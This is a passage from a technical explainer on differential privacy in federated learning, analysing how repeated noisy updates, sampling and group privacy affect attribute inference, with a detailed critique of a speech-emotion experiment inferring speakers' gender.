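A total ε that covers every planned update can still be too large to give useful protection. If the designer had kept the original noise at twice the sensitivity, the correct total for twenty updates would have been ε = 11.5. An attacker could have been right 87% of the time without violating that guarantee. So when an averaging attack succeeds against a system with a stated ε, the ε may have covered only one update, the client may have sent more updates than planned, or the total may have been too large to rule out the attack.

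The total should include everything a client releases from the same data. Steinke gives the example of an employer that regularly receives a count of employees in cancer treatment. Each count reveals little on its own, but an increase on the day somebody joins the company may reveal that person's diagnosis. Composition also covers releases to organisations that never coordinate. If the phone's recordings help train a second company's model, those updates count towards the same total, since an attacker might obtain both sets.

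### Why random sampling may not help

When each round of training uses a random sample, analysts can often prove a smaller ε. If a release is (ε, δ)-differentially private and each unit enters the sample with probability at most p, then under suitable sampling schemes δ falls to pδ and ε to

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\left(1 + p(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right)$$

With p = 0.1, amplification by sampling reduces an ε of 0.5 to 0.063. Part of this reduction comes from the rounds that leave the client out. The rest, as Steinke explains, comes from the attacker's uncertainty about whether a given round included the client. The theorem of Dong and colleagues also assumes that nobody releases the list of sampled clients.

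A server that sees who sent each update knows which phones were sampled. Once the phone's update arrives, p = 1, and the formula gives the original ε of 0.5. The rounds the phone sits out reveal nothing about its recordings, but they no longer add privacy to the updates it sends.

The difference is large over a whole run. In the opening simulation's 200 rounds, one client in ten is chosen each time, with μ = 0.5 for a round in which the client takes part. If a trusted component releases one noisy sum per round and participation stays secret, an approximation from *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) multiplies μ by the participation probability p. The series then has μ = 0.1 × 0.5 × √200, or 0.71, and the best possible accuracy is about 64%. If the server instead sees about twenty named updates with the same noise, the series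 has μ = 0.5 × √20, or 2.24, and the best possible accuracy is 87%.

With named updates, each client's protection also depends on how often the server happened to pick it. In that simulation, the usual range of 12 to 28 updates per client puts the best possible accuracy between 81% and 91%. To promise every client the same minimum protection, a designer needs a firm cap on each client's updates, not just a limit on the average.

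Sampling within a client can still help protect single records. Everybody may know that a hospital takes part in every round without knowing which patients' records it drew for a particular batch. If the hospital adds noise to the gradient of each batch, its patients benefit from that uncertainty. The phone's owner gains little from the same approach, because every batch of recordings contains the same voice.

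### Bounds on a particular inference

Cherubin and colleagues directly bound the success of a specified attack after many training steps, without using ε. They study DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training. At each step, it draws a random batch of records, clips each record's gradient to length at most C and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Their attacker sees the model after every step and knows all the training data except the secret. They note that an attacker in federated learning may have access to the intermediate steps in practice.

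In their version of membership inference, the attacker has to work out which of two candidate records was in the training data. After T steps, the accuracy is at most about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where p is the probability that a batch includes the record and σ is the noise as a multiple of C. Swapping one record for the other can move the sum of gradients by 2C, so μ is 2/σ, and with p = 1 this is the same accuracy bound as before.

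For attribute inference, the attacker knows everything in a record except one sensitive value, such as a person's age. Changing only the age may move the gradient much less than replacing the whole record. At each step, the researchers therefore calculate a record's gradient with every possible value of the attribute and measure the largest distance between any two of the results. They take R_t to be the greatest such distance for any record in the batch. The accuracy is then at most about

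$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p}{2\sigma C}\sqrt{R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_T^2}\right)$$

If every R_t takes its maximum value of 2C, this becomes the membership bound. Cherubin and colleagues explain that no better limit is possible without measuring the gradients, because a contrived model's gradient could reverse completely when the attribute changed. In their full analysis, the time needed to measure the gradients grows with the square of the number of possible attribute values.

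They calculated these limits for two neural networks. One used 32,561 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the secret was the person's age. The other used the purchase histories of 197,324 shoppers, and the secret was whether a shopper had bought a particular item.

| Training data | Limit for membership inference | Limit for attribute inference |
|---|---|---|
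| Census records | 56% | 53% (age) |
| Purchase histories | 57% | 51% (one item) |

*Highest possible attack accuracy, assuming equally likely alternatives, from Cherubin and colleagues.*

These are calculated upper limits, so a real attack could be less successful. The same noise can protect an attribute better than it protects membership. For the purchase histories, an attacker who accepted a 10% false alarm rate could detect up to 23% of members but at most 11% of the purchases, which is barely better than chance.

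Both formulas replace the complicated distribution that random batches produce with a single normal distribution. Cherubin and colleagues checked this approximation for the membership bound against a precise numerical method. When σ was at least 1 and each step drew one record in a thousand, the two methods' security scores, which run from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.01 for up to 50 passes over the data and by about 0.02 at 100 passes. They advise against using the bound when σ is below 1 because the error becomes large.

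The factor p again relies on the sampling being secret. If an observer knows which updates came from the client, p is 1 and only those n updates count. The attribute bound then has the same form as the accuracy of the weighted attack in the previous section, which combined the signal-to-noise ratios of all the rounds.

Such a bound would be very useful for the phone because it would depend on how much gender actually changes the updates, not on the worst case that clipping allows. But it would be hard to calculate. A computer can change the age in a census record and recompute the gradient, but a voice recording has no separate entry for gender. The client would have to change all its recordings at once to match how they would have sounded from a speaker of another gender.

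## Whether the guarantee covers the attribute at all

If the phone's owner were a man instead of a woman, every recording on the phone would be different. Many differential privacy guarantees cover a change to only one recording. With such a guarantee, an ε of 0.5 limits what an observer can learn about any single recording but puts almost no limit on what they can learn about the owner's gender.

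### One recording or all fifty

Suppose the phone holds 50 recordings. To protect each one, the client computes a separate gradient for every recording, clips it to length 1, sums the 50 gradients and adds noise with a standard deviation of 19.4 to each parameter. Replacing one recording can move the sum by at most 2, so one update has the same ε of 0.5 as in the earlier example. But replacing all 50 can move the sum by as much as 100, about five times the standard deviation of the noise.

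Group privacy is the protection that a record-level guarantee implies for a change to k records. With δ = 0, the reasoning is simple. Replace the records one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so k replacements change it by at most e^(kε). When δ is above zero, it grows even faster. Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *ULDP-FL*, give the rule for turning a record-level guarantee into one for k records:

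$$(\varepsilon, \delta) \;\rightarrow\; \left(k\varepsilon,\; k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)$$

For the phone, k = 50, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, so the new ε is 25 and the new δ is about 22 million. Because δ is added to the limit on an outcome's probability, a δ of 1 or more leaves that probability unrestricted. Even with δ = 0, the guarantee would be nearly useless, because an ε of 25 allows an update to be 72 billion times as likely from one gender as from the other.

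The exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives a meaningful but not reassuring number. Dong and colleagues proved that a change to k records multiplies μ by k. Here μ rises from 0.10 to 5.2, so the best possible attacker could be right 99.5% of the time after a single update. Bun and Steinke measured privacy loss with ρ, which adds up over updates. They showed that a change to k records multiplies ρ by at most k², and that Gaussian noise reaches this bound, whereas observing n updates multiplies ρ by n. A change to 50 recordings in one update therefore causes as much privacy loss as a change to one recording observed over 2,500 updates.

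Kato and colleagues calculated how much a typical guarantee weakens over a long training run, assuming 100,000 steps, each using a random 1% of the records, with noise of five times the sensitivity. The total ε was 2.85 for one record, 2,100 for a group of 32 and 11,400 for a group of 64. Their conversion method is somewhat loose, but a tighter one would have to lower the group figures enormously to make them useful.

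An attack can fail even when the bound is empty. Suppose that a change of gender shifts each recording's gradient by only 0.1, always in the same direction. The sum then shifts by 5. If the privacy noise is the only other source of variation, the attacker is right about 55% of the time with one update, 72% with twenty and 90% with a hundred. The record-level guarantee has no bearing on whether the true shift is 0.1 or the maximum of 2.

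### Protecting the whole client

The client can extend the guarantee to gender by clipping the whole update instead of each recording's gradient. The sensitivity is then 2, as in the earlier example, and the same noise gives ε = 0.5 for a change to the client's entire dataset, including any change of speaker.

| What the client clips | What changes | Largest movement | Best possible accuracy, 1 update | Best possible accuracy, 20 updates |
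|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each recording's gradient | One recording | 2 | 52% | 59% |
| Each recording's gradient | All 50 recordings | 100 | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| The whole update | All 50 recordings | 2 | 52% | 59% |

*Noise with a standard deviation of 19.4 and a clipping length of 1.*

The stronger guarantee may make the useful signal up to 50 times weaker relative to the noise. When the client clips each recording's gradient to length 1, the sum of 50 gradients that point in the same direction can have a length of up to 50. When it clips the whole update instead, the length can't exceed 1, but the noise is the same.

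Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) state in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that neighbouring datasets must differ in all the data containing information about the protected person or secret. For a phone with one owner, that means all of the client's data. Feng and colleagues chose this unit for the speech model and called the result user-level differential privacy.

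Several clients can hold records about the same person. Kato and colleagues consider people who hold credit cards with several companies or receive treatment at several hospitals. Protecting only one organisation's records about a person leaves the other organisations' records uncovered, so the researchers limit each person's combined influence across all the organisations. A guarantee that covers only the data from one time window has a similar gap, since the owner's gender is the same in the next window.

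### A test on photographs of faces

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tested record-level and client-level protection against the attack that Melis and colleagues designed. Between 5 and 30 clients trained a neural network for 300 rounds to recognise gender in photographs, using a collection of more than 13,000 photographs of about 5,800 people. The attacker tried to infer race, which the network did not need. In each round, the attacker computed gradients from photographs with and without the trait and used them to train a classifier. Only the attacker and the target client held photographs with the trait.

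Each client added noise during its own training to provide record-level protection. The server provided client-level protection by clipping the clients' updates and adding noise to the combined result. The researchers first looked for settings that left the gender classifier usable, then ran the attack.

| Defence | 5 clients | 10 clients | 20 clients | 30 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
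| Record-level, ε = 10.7 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Client-level, ε = 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

*Success of the attack on race, from Naseri and colleagues. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a case with the trait above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.*

Neither defence made much difference. Record-level noise did protect individual records in a separate membership inference experiment, where an ε of 8.6 cut the accuracy of the strongest attack on an image classifier from 91% to 53%. The theory predicts this contrast, because race was a trait of many photographs at once.

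The client-level guarantee covered the trait, but an ε of 8.1 allows a two-way guess to be right up to 99.97% of the time, so the attack's success didn't contradict it. With ten clients, a stricter ε of 4.7 reduced the gender classifier's accuracy from 89% to 57%, little better than chance. Central noise usually harms the model less when many clients share it. In this experiment, though, adding clients also weakened the attack, probably by diluting the target's contribution, and with 30 clients the attack failed even without a defence.

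Naseri and colleagues use "local" for record-level noise and "central" for client-level noise, so their comparison changes both the unit of privacy and where the noise is added. They did not test client-level noise added by the client itself, which is what the phone in the opening example needs. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that it reduced the leak of gender when the attacker had one update.

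### Guesses that don't need the person's data

Client-level protection limits only what the phone's own data reveal. If the owner is called Maria, anyone who knows her name can probably guess her gender without seeing an update, and adding noise to the updates can't prevent that.

Differential privacy is designed to allow inferences from general patterns. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, give the example of Mr S, a smoker. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can conclude that his risk is high. The studies did not violate his privacy, since they would have reached the same result without him. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly points out that a privacy definition that compares what an attacker believes before and after a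 release would count the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a breach.

In a study of the 2020 US census, Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied that the predictions described a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not any person's census form. A voter who moved to another neighbourhood could get a different prediction.

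Han and Wang dispute this boundary in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. They use the term "non-independent reasoning" for learning about one person from other people's records. They argue that it can disclose private information if it is accurate enough, even when the answers satisfy differential privacy.

The disagreement affects how researchers measure attribute inference. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, give an attacker a trained model and part of a record, and ask for the missing sensitive value. The record comes from either the training data or the general population. They define the attacker's advantage as the difference in success rate between the two groups. An attacker who is right about 95% of people in both groups therefore has no advantage.

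Yeom and colleagues also considered comparing the attacker with someone who makes the best possible guess without the model. They preferred their own definition because a model that learns a pattern in the population would score badly under that comparison even if it revealed nothing specific to its training records. Their definition also allows a differential privacy guarantee to limit attribute advantage, because any attacker with an attribute advantage can use it to infer membership with the same advantage. A guarantee with δ = 0 limits membership advantage to e^ε − 1, which is about 10.5 percentage points when ε = 0.1.

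*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks on models trained on hospital and census records with imputation, which fills in a missing value from the known ones using general statistics. A neural network did the imputation without access to the attacked models. Several earlier attacks did worse than imputation. On patients' ethnicity, the attack by Yeom and colleagues was right 58% of the time, while always guessing the most common value was right 72% of the time.

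An attack that examined the model's individual neurons did better. With 5,000 similar patient records to learn from, 62 of imputation's 100 most confident guesses of Hispanic ethnicity were correct, compared with 64 of the attack's. With only 50 records, the counts fell to 24 and 50. The attacker had learned from the model about the population from which the training data came.

Record-level differential privacy with ε = 1 did not stop the attribute inference attack. With this protection, the attack was right 49% of the time for patients in the training data and 48% for other patients, an advantage of one percentage point under the definition by Yeom and colleagues. But an attacker with 50 records still did 22 points better with the model than without it. Removing about 39 of the most exposed patients from the training data and retraining the model also left about 23 of them exposed.

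The one-point gap measures the risk patients took by contributing their records, while the 22-point gap measures what access to the model added to the attacker's knowledge. Differential privacy limits only the first risk. Jayaraman and Evans argue that the second still matters when the population's statistics are not public, and that people cannot avoid it by withholding their data.

The dispute matters less for the phone, because the attack is a breach under either view. The attacker relies on general knowledge of how women's and men's voices affect updates, but the updates reveal the owner's gender only because her own recordings produced them. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) considers most property inference a minor risk because it concerns whole datasets, but makes an exception for a phone that trains on its owner's health measurements.

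### What an attack has to beat

A fair test compares the attacker with one who has the same public recordings and background information but no updates from the client. If 70% of the clients are men and the attacker knows only that, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time, so an attack with the same accuracy shows no gain from the updates. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because a constant guess scores 50% whatever the share of men. If the attacker also knows the owners' names, the attacker without updates must be allowed to guess from them too. To show that repetition matters, a study must also compare attacks that use many updates with attacks that use one, on the same clients and with the same knowledge.

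Kulynych and colleagues also measure how much a release raises the attacker's success rate above that of the best guess made without it. For the state-level tables from the 2020 US census, which have an ε of 10.6, the standard conversion from ε gives an upper limit of more than 99 percentage points on this increase for attribute inference. An analysis based on the full trade-off between false alarms and missed detections lowers the limit to 52 points.

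### Definitions that protect the attribute itself

A designer could also specify gender as the secret, instead of protecting everything about the client. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) treats a dataset as a table with a row for each record and a column for each attribute. Its definitions protect facts about a column, whereas differential privacy protects the rows. Dataset attribute privacy would let a hospital hide the proportion of its patients who have a disease, even if the disease's overall prevalence is public. Distributional attribute privacy hides a property of the population or process that generated the data.

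Both definitions use a framework called Pufferfish. The designer lists pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to tell apart, along with a set Θ of probability distributions that might have produced the data X. A procedure M meets the definition if, for every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every distribution θ in Θ under which both are possible, and every set T of outputs,

$$P[M(X) \in T \mid s_i, \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(X) \in T \mid s_j, \theta] + \delta$$

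For the phone, the secrets would be "the owner is a woman" and "the owner is a man". The noise would have to hide only the difference that gender makes to the updates, which could be much smaller than the largest difference between the updates from any two sets of recordings.

The saving depends on assumptions that differential privacy does not need. If real voices follow a distribution outside Θ, the guarantee may fail. Zhang and colleagues assume that records are independent draws from one distribution. Their simplest method for dataset attributes also assumes that the attributes are jointly normal, though they relax this with approximations, and that the released statistic and the secret are both linear, like an average. A neural network's update is not a linear function of the recordings used to train it. A general method exists, but it may require an exponential number of comparisons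 between distributions.

Hiding an attribute can also conflict with the purpose of the system. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies dataset attribute privacy to advertising measurements and argues that any minimally useful system must reveal something new about its audience. A similar conflict might arise in a speech model if women and men expressed emotion differently.

Repeated updates create another difficulty, because the total loss of attribute privacy can exceed the sum of the losses from each update. Suppose a client holds two independent random bits, and the secret is whether they are equal. Publishing either bit alone reveals nothing about the secret, so each release has ε = 0, but publishing both reveals it completely. Each release is safe only while the observer does not know the other bit. A phone that trains on the same recordings in every round could lose protection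 in the same way, so a guarantee for its owner's gender would have to cover the whole series of updates from the start.

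## An experiment that varied the number of leaked updates

In the simulation behind the opening example, Feng and colleagues gave an attacker 1, 5, 10 or all of a client's noisy updates and measured how often the attacker correctly inferred the speaker's gender. This was an early direct test of how repeated observation affects attribute inference. With weak noise, the attack regained much of its effectiveness as the attacker saw more updates. The attack stayed near chance under strong noise, even with every update, but the differential privacy guarantee was far too loose to explain that result.

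### How the attack works

The attack comes from the 2021 paper, in which Feng and colleagues applied it to updates without noise. They used three research collections of emotional speech: IEMOCAP (10 speakers), MSP-Improv (12) and CREMA-D (91). They kept only recordings of neutral, happy, sad or angry speech, which left about 2,900 to 4,800 in each collection.

IEMOCAP has ten speakers and MSP-Improv has twelve, which would be too few clients for federated learning, so the researchers divided each speaker's recordings among ten clients, as if each person owned ten devices. In CREMA-D, each speaker was one client. The average client trained on about 24 recordings in IEMOCAP, 31 in MSP-Improv and 42 in CREMA-D.

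The emotion model's input is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that software computes from each recording. One feature set, EmoBase, consists of 988 acoustic measurements. Another, APC, consists of 512 numbers from a neural network trained on speech. For each speaker, the researchers rescaled the features to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes the most obvious clue to gender, the difference in average pitch, so the attack must rely on subtler clues, such as how the features vary together.

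To attack the IEMOCAP clients, the attacker trains five imitation models, known as shadow models, on the other two collections. The researchers rotated the collections so that each served once as the target. The attacker never has recordings of the targeted speakers or any others from the same collection.

The classifier learns to infer gender from the shadow models' updates, mainly from changes in the first layer of the emotion model. With EmoBase features, that layer has about 253,000 weights. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns in the changes to these weights, and the classifier combines their output with the changes in the layer's 256 bias terms to predict gender. In 2021, Feng and colleagues compared the emotion model's layers across six feature sets and all three collections. With federated averaging, the attack inferred gender correctly 70% to 94% of the time from the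 first layer's update, 52% to 61% from the second's and 50% to 59% from the third's.

The structure of the network explains much of this difference. The gradient of a first-layer weight is an input feature multiplied by an error signal, averaged over the recordings, so the first layer's update is a weighted mixture of the client's features. Later layers work on values that the network has already transformed to recognise emotion.

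### The attack with one noisy update

In 2022, Feng and colleagues added noise to this set-up. In each of the 200 rounds, a chosen client made one pass over its recordings in batches of 20, clipped its update with a threshold of 0.25 and added Gaussian noise. They tested four privacy levels, from ε = 50 (least noise) to ε = 5 (most noise).

The researchers then picked n of the client's updates at random, combined them and used the classifier to predict the client's gender. They did this ten times for each client. The updates could come from any point in the run, so a sample of five could come from rounds 3, 48, 90, 151 and 196. The "all" setting used every update from a client, which was about twenty for a typical client.

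| Collection and features | No noise | ε = 50 | ε = 25 | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, EmoBase | 82.5% | 51.7% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| IEMOCAP, APC | 90.7% | 60.4% | 53.2% | 51.9% | 48.9% |
| CREMA-D, EmoBase | 80.1% | 69.3% | 58.6% | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| CREMA-D, APC | 78.4% | 64.0% | 53.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MSP-Improv, EmoBase | 89.1% | 62.2% | 53.8% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
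| MSP-Improv, APC | 93.2% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 49.8% | 50.0% |

*Balanced accuracy of the gender attack with one update, from Feng and colleagues.*

Even the weakest noise cut the attack's balanced accuracy from 78–93% to 52–69%. At ε = 10 and ε = 5, the attack did about as well as guessing.

The emotion model lost much less accuracy. Its balanced accuracy over the four emotions, where guessing scores 25%, was between 47% and 66% without noise. Noise at ε = 50 changed this by between −2.2 and +0.2 percentage points. The loss was between 0.8 and 3.4 points at ε = 10, and between 3.0 and 8.8 at ε = 5. A designer who expected only one update to leak could reasonably have chosen ε = 25, which lowered the emotion model's accuracy by at most about 3 points and held the attack to 59% or less.

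### The attack with several updates

That choice looks worse once the attacker has more updates. At ε = 50 and ε = 25, the attack became much more accurate as n increased. At ε = 50, it reached a balanced accuracy of 82.3% with all of a client's updates. At ε = 10 and ε = 5, accuracy hardly rose, even with every update.

A later version of the 2021 paper by Feng and colleagues reports the same pattern when the client sends the gradient from a single batch instead of the result of a full pass. A guarantee of ε = 1,000, with δ = 0.1, greatly weakened the attack on one update, but the attacker could infer gender again by combining several. Under the strong guarantees, combining updates did not help the attacker. The emotion model's accuracy fell substantially when ε was 10 or less.

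The illustrative model with fixed variation between speakers gives an idea of how steep the rise should be. It needs only two measurements. For CREMA-D with EmoBase features, accuracy without noise was 80.1%, which sets the ceiling. Accuracy with one update at ε = 50 was 69.3%, which sets the amount of noise. If the gap between women and men is d = 1, the fixed variation is t = 0.59 and the noise is s = 0.80. Then

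$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{0.35 + 0.63/n}}\right)$$

which gives about 77% for five updates, 78% for ten and 79% for twenty. Most of the gain comes from the first five updates, because by then the differences between speakers already matter more than the remaining noise.

Feng and colleagues plot the results for several updates as curves and state only the 82.3% in the text, without naming the collection or the features. If that value is for CREMA-D with EmoBase features, it is about three points above the model's prediction and two above its ceiling. A result could exceed the ceiling because the ceiling comes from a single noiseless update, which still varies from round to round as the shared model changes and the client reshuffles its recordings. Averaging several updates can remove some of that variation as well as the noise.

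The 82.3% success rate fits other combinations better. With twenty updates at ε = 50, the same calculation predicts 81% for IEMOCAP with APC features, 81% for MSP-Improv with APC and 83% for MSP-Improv with EmoBase. So 82.3% is about what averaging should achieve, though one value of unknown origin is a weak test of the formula.

The model is less accurate when the noise is strong. The amount of noise is inversely proportional to ε, so halving ε should double s. On that assumption, the model predicts the following for CREMA-D with EmoBase features.

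| Privacy level | Predicted, 1 update | Measured, 1 update | Predicted, 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 25 | 62% | 58.6% | 77% |
| ε = 10 | 55% | 52.2% | 68% |
| ε = 5 | 52% | 50.1% | 61% |

*Predictions from the two-parameter fit; measurements from Feng and colleagues.*

The measured accuracy with one update is two to three points below each prediction. With twenty updates, accuracy should have risen visibly at ε = 10 and at least somewhat at ε = 5. The nearly flat curves suggest that this classifier failed to use information the updates still contained.

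### A classifier that had never seen noise

The most likely reason is that the experiment reused the 2021 classifier, which had been trained only on clean updates. Strong noise made the real updates look unlike its training examples. In four of the 24 tests with noise in the table of measured results, its balanced accuracy was exactly 50.0%, the score of a classifier that assigns every client the same label. Averaging twenty updates reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5, but the average at ε = 5 is still noisier than a single update at ε = 25, where the classifier already performed badly.

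A real attacker would not have this handicap, because the training program contains the clipping threshold and the noise settings. The attacker can therefore clip and add noise in the shadow training too. To attack averages of twenty updates, the attacker can train a classifier on averages of twenty noisy shadow updates, and the classifier would learn to ignore the directions in which noise hides the signal. The 2022 paper does not include this attack, which would be the most informative addition to it.

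Other work on speech supports the suspicion that a different classifier would do better. In *Privacy Risks in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Alsenani, Guha and Vinciarelli (2023) studied how gender leakage depends on the attacker's type of model, architecture and training method. In *VoxGuard*, a study of recordings instead of model updates, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) found that simple attacks could recover gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech. Attackers who adapted their models were far more successful at identifying people while keeping false alarms rare. Feng and Narayanan, two of the three researchers behind the 2022 experiment, also worked on *VoxGuard*.

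### What the guarantee allowed

If the privacy guarantee itself had limited the attack at ε = 5, a better classifier would not help. The noise settings show that it did not. Feng and colleagues took their formula from Wei, Li and colleagues (2020), in *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2qT\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here Δ is the sensitivity, T is the number of rounds and q is the share of clients in each round. With T = 200 and q = 0.1, an average client sends qT = 20 updates, so the stated ε is a total budget for about twenty updates. The attacker's success rose from near chance to 82.3% while the updates stayed within that budget. A client that the server happened to pick 28 times did exceed it.

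Feng and colleagues expected the attack to improve with the number of leaked updates, n, because privacy losses add up, citing basic composition. But their noise formula already accounted for the repeated updates. The attack could succeed because a total ε of 50 gives almost no privacy guarantee.

They also set δ = 0.5. A client that published one of its recordings outright half the time, and sent nothing otherwise, would satisfy differential privacy with this δ even at ε = 0. If 0.5 had been the δ for a single update, basic composition would have raised it to 1 after two updates, leaving no guarantee.

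Such a large δ also allows much less noise. The square root in the formula is √(2 × 20 × 0.693), or 5.27, and dividing it by the total ε of 5 gives a noise multiplier of 1.05, meaning that the noise added to each update is 1.05 times the sensitivity. With a more usual δ of 0.00001, the same ε would have required a multiplier of about 4.3.

| Stated total ε | Noise multiplier | Exact total ε at δ = 0.5 | Best possible accuracy, 1 update | Best possible accuracy, 20 updates |
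|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | about 900 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 25 | 0.21 | 224 | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 35 | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 8.0 | 68% | 98% |

*Calculated from the published settings. The accuracies are limits on telling apart two datasets that differ in one recording.*

Even at ε = 5, the guarantee would have allowed an attacker to identify, with 68% accuracy after one update and 98% after twenty, which of two recordings a client had used. The gender attack scored about 50% in both cases. The guarantee did not rule out a much stronger attack, but gender may not affect the updates enough to make one possible.

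The third column shows that the formula does not ensure the stated guarantee. In the proof by Wei and colleagues, ln(1/δ) equals an expression with several terms, and the last step drops a negative one. This gives an upper limit on ln(1/δ), and so a lower limit on δ, when a guarantee needs an upper limit on δ. The error is harmless in some of their experiments, which use a target δ of 0.001. If every client joins every round, the exact calculation confirms the guarantee at ε = 5, but at ε = 20 the true δ is about 0.12. With a target δ of 0.5, the formula already fails at ε = 5, where the true δ is 0.76.

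### One recording or one speaker

All these limits concern a single recording. Both papers call their method user-level differential privacy, but they define neighbouring datasets as differing in one sample. Wei and colleagues clip the gradient of each recording to a maximum length of C and average the results, so replacing one of a client's N recordings moves the average by at most 2C/N. Multiplying this bound by the learning rate η gives the sensitivity, 2ηC/N.

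Feng and colleagues use the same sensitivity, but their published algorithm clips the gradient of the whole client. Replacing the speaker changes the entire dataset, so it could reverse the clipped gradient and move the update by up to 2ηC. For an average CREMA-D client with 42 training recordings, that is 42 times the movement the noise was meant to hide. At ε = 5, the noise is only about 0.025 times the sensitivity for the whole client, so a perfect attacker could tell two speakers apart with near certainty after one update. The experiment therefore gives no meaningful guarantee for gender at any of its four privacy levels.

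Clipping the whole gradient also undermines the guarantee for a single recording, because an unusual recording can have a gradient large enough to dominate the average. Clipping the average does not restore the limit of 2C/N. The formula assumes that a client trains on all its recordings in one step, but the simulated clients used batches of 20. Each recording therefore had a larger share of the step that used it and affected later steps as well.

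The simulation probably added far more noise than the formula prescribes. With the published settings, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0000012 for the CREMA-D client's noise at ε = 25. Feng and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios at that ε which imply that the model's weights were only about 5 to 11 times as large as the noise. If the noise had matched the formula, the weights would have been around 0.00001, which is implausibly small for a working network.

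One possible explanation is that the code left out the learning rate, which would make the noise 2,000 times larger. But if only the noise had been larger, even a perfect attacker could have scored no more than 54% with one CREMA-D update at ε = 50, and the actual attack scored as much as 69%. The clipped updates were therefore probably larger too. If both grew by the same factor, the noise multipliers in the table are still correct.

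### Few voices

The experiment has fewer speakers than its number of clients suggests. IEMOCAP's 100 possible clients come from only ten speakers, five male and five female. If the classifier always mistakes one woman for a man, all ten of her clients count as errors and balanced accuracy drops by 10 percentage points. One such speaker lowers it by about 8 points in MSP-Improv, but only about 1 in CREMA-D. The CREMA-D results are therefore the most reliable, and the attack without noise did worst on that dataset. Feng and colleagues suggest that CREMA-D's more varied speakers made the attack harder.

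Each speaker in IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv was split into ten clients, so "all updates" means the roughly twenty sent by one client. An observer who knew that the ten devices belonged to one person could have averaged about 200 updates. Under the noise settings for ε = 10, the model fitted to CREMA-D predicts 78% accuracy for 200 updates and 68% for twenty.

### Later tests

Several groups have built on the experiment, but no independent replication that varies the number of updates seems to have appeared by 2026. The closest is *Investigating Effective Speaker Property Privacy Protection in Federated Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used CREMA-D, the same network and the same noise formula, and reserved 30 of the speakers for the attacker's shadow training. Without a defence, the attack's balanced accuracy for gender was between 80% and 84%, close to the earlier result, so the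 leak is reproducible. The attack also inferred age and race, with balanced accuracies of 84% to 87% and 78% to 85%.

Tan and colleagues then compared adding noise to the updates with adding noise to the voice itself. In their method, the client converts a recording's gender, age or race into a list of numbers, replaces it with a randomly chosen list, favouring similar ones, and synthesises the sentence again in the altered voice. The emotion model trains on the result. This protected the chosen attribute better than adding noise to the updates, and reduced accuracy less. *General or Specific?* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion for gender alone. In *Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning against Attribute Inference Attack for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead designed the emotion model to filter out sensitive information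 and focus on emotion.

If the client alters the voice in each recording once and keeps the result, every later update reflects the same altered voices, so an attacker cannot recover the originals by averaging over rounds. But the client draws a separate replacement voice for each recording, and a single update combines dozens of them. Because voices similar to the original are more likely to be chosen, their average may still point towards the speaker's true gender, so even the first update could give an attacker some of the benefit of averaging.

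How much a client's gender affects its updates also depends on the shared model. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, attacked three large speech recognition models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper, after each had trained on one sentence from a speaker. The attacker saw one update without privacy noise. Accuracy for gender was only 64%, 63% and 46%, respectively. Accuracy was between 94% and 100% for telling speakers aged 18 to 24 from those aged 35 to 44, and between 80% and 100% for telling native from non-native accents.

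Their attack was cruder than the one on the emotion model. It reduced each block of parameters to four summary statistics and chose the group with the nearest average, so a better classifier might recover more information about gender. Al-Ali and colleagues propose another explanation, which is that the large models had already been trained on many men's and women's voices, so they needed little adjustment for another speaker of either gender but a lot for an unfamiliar accent. The emotion model was trained from scratch.

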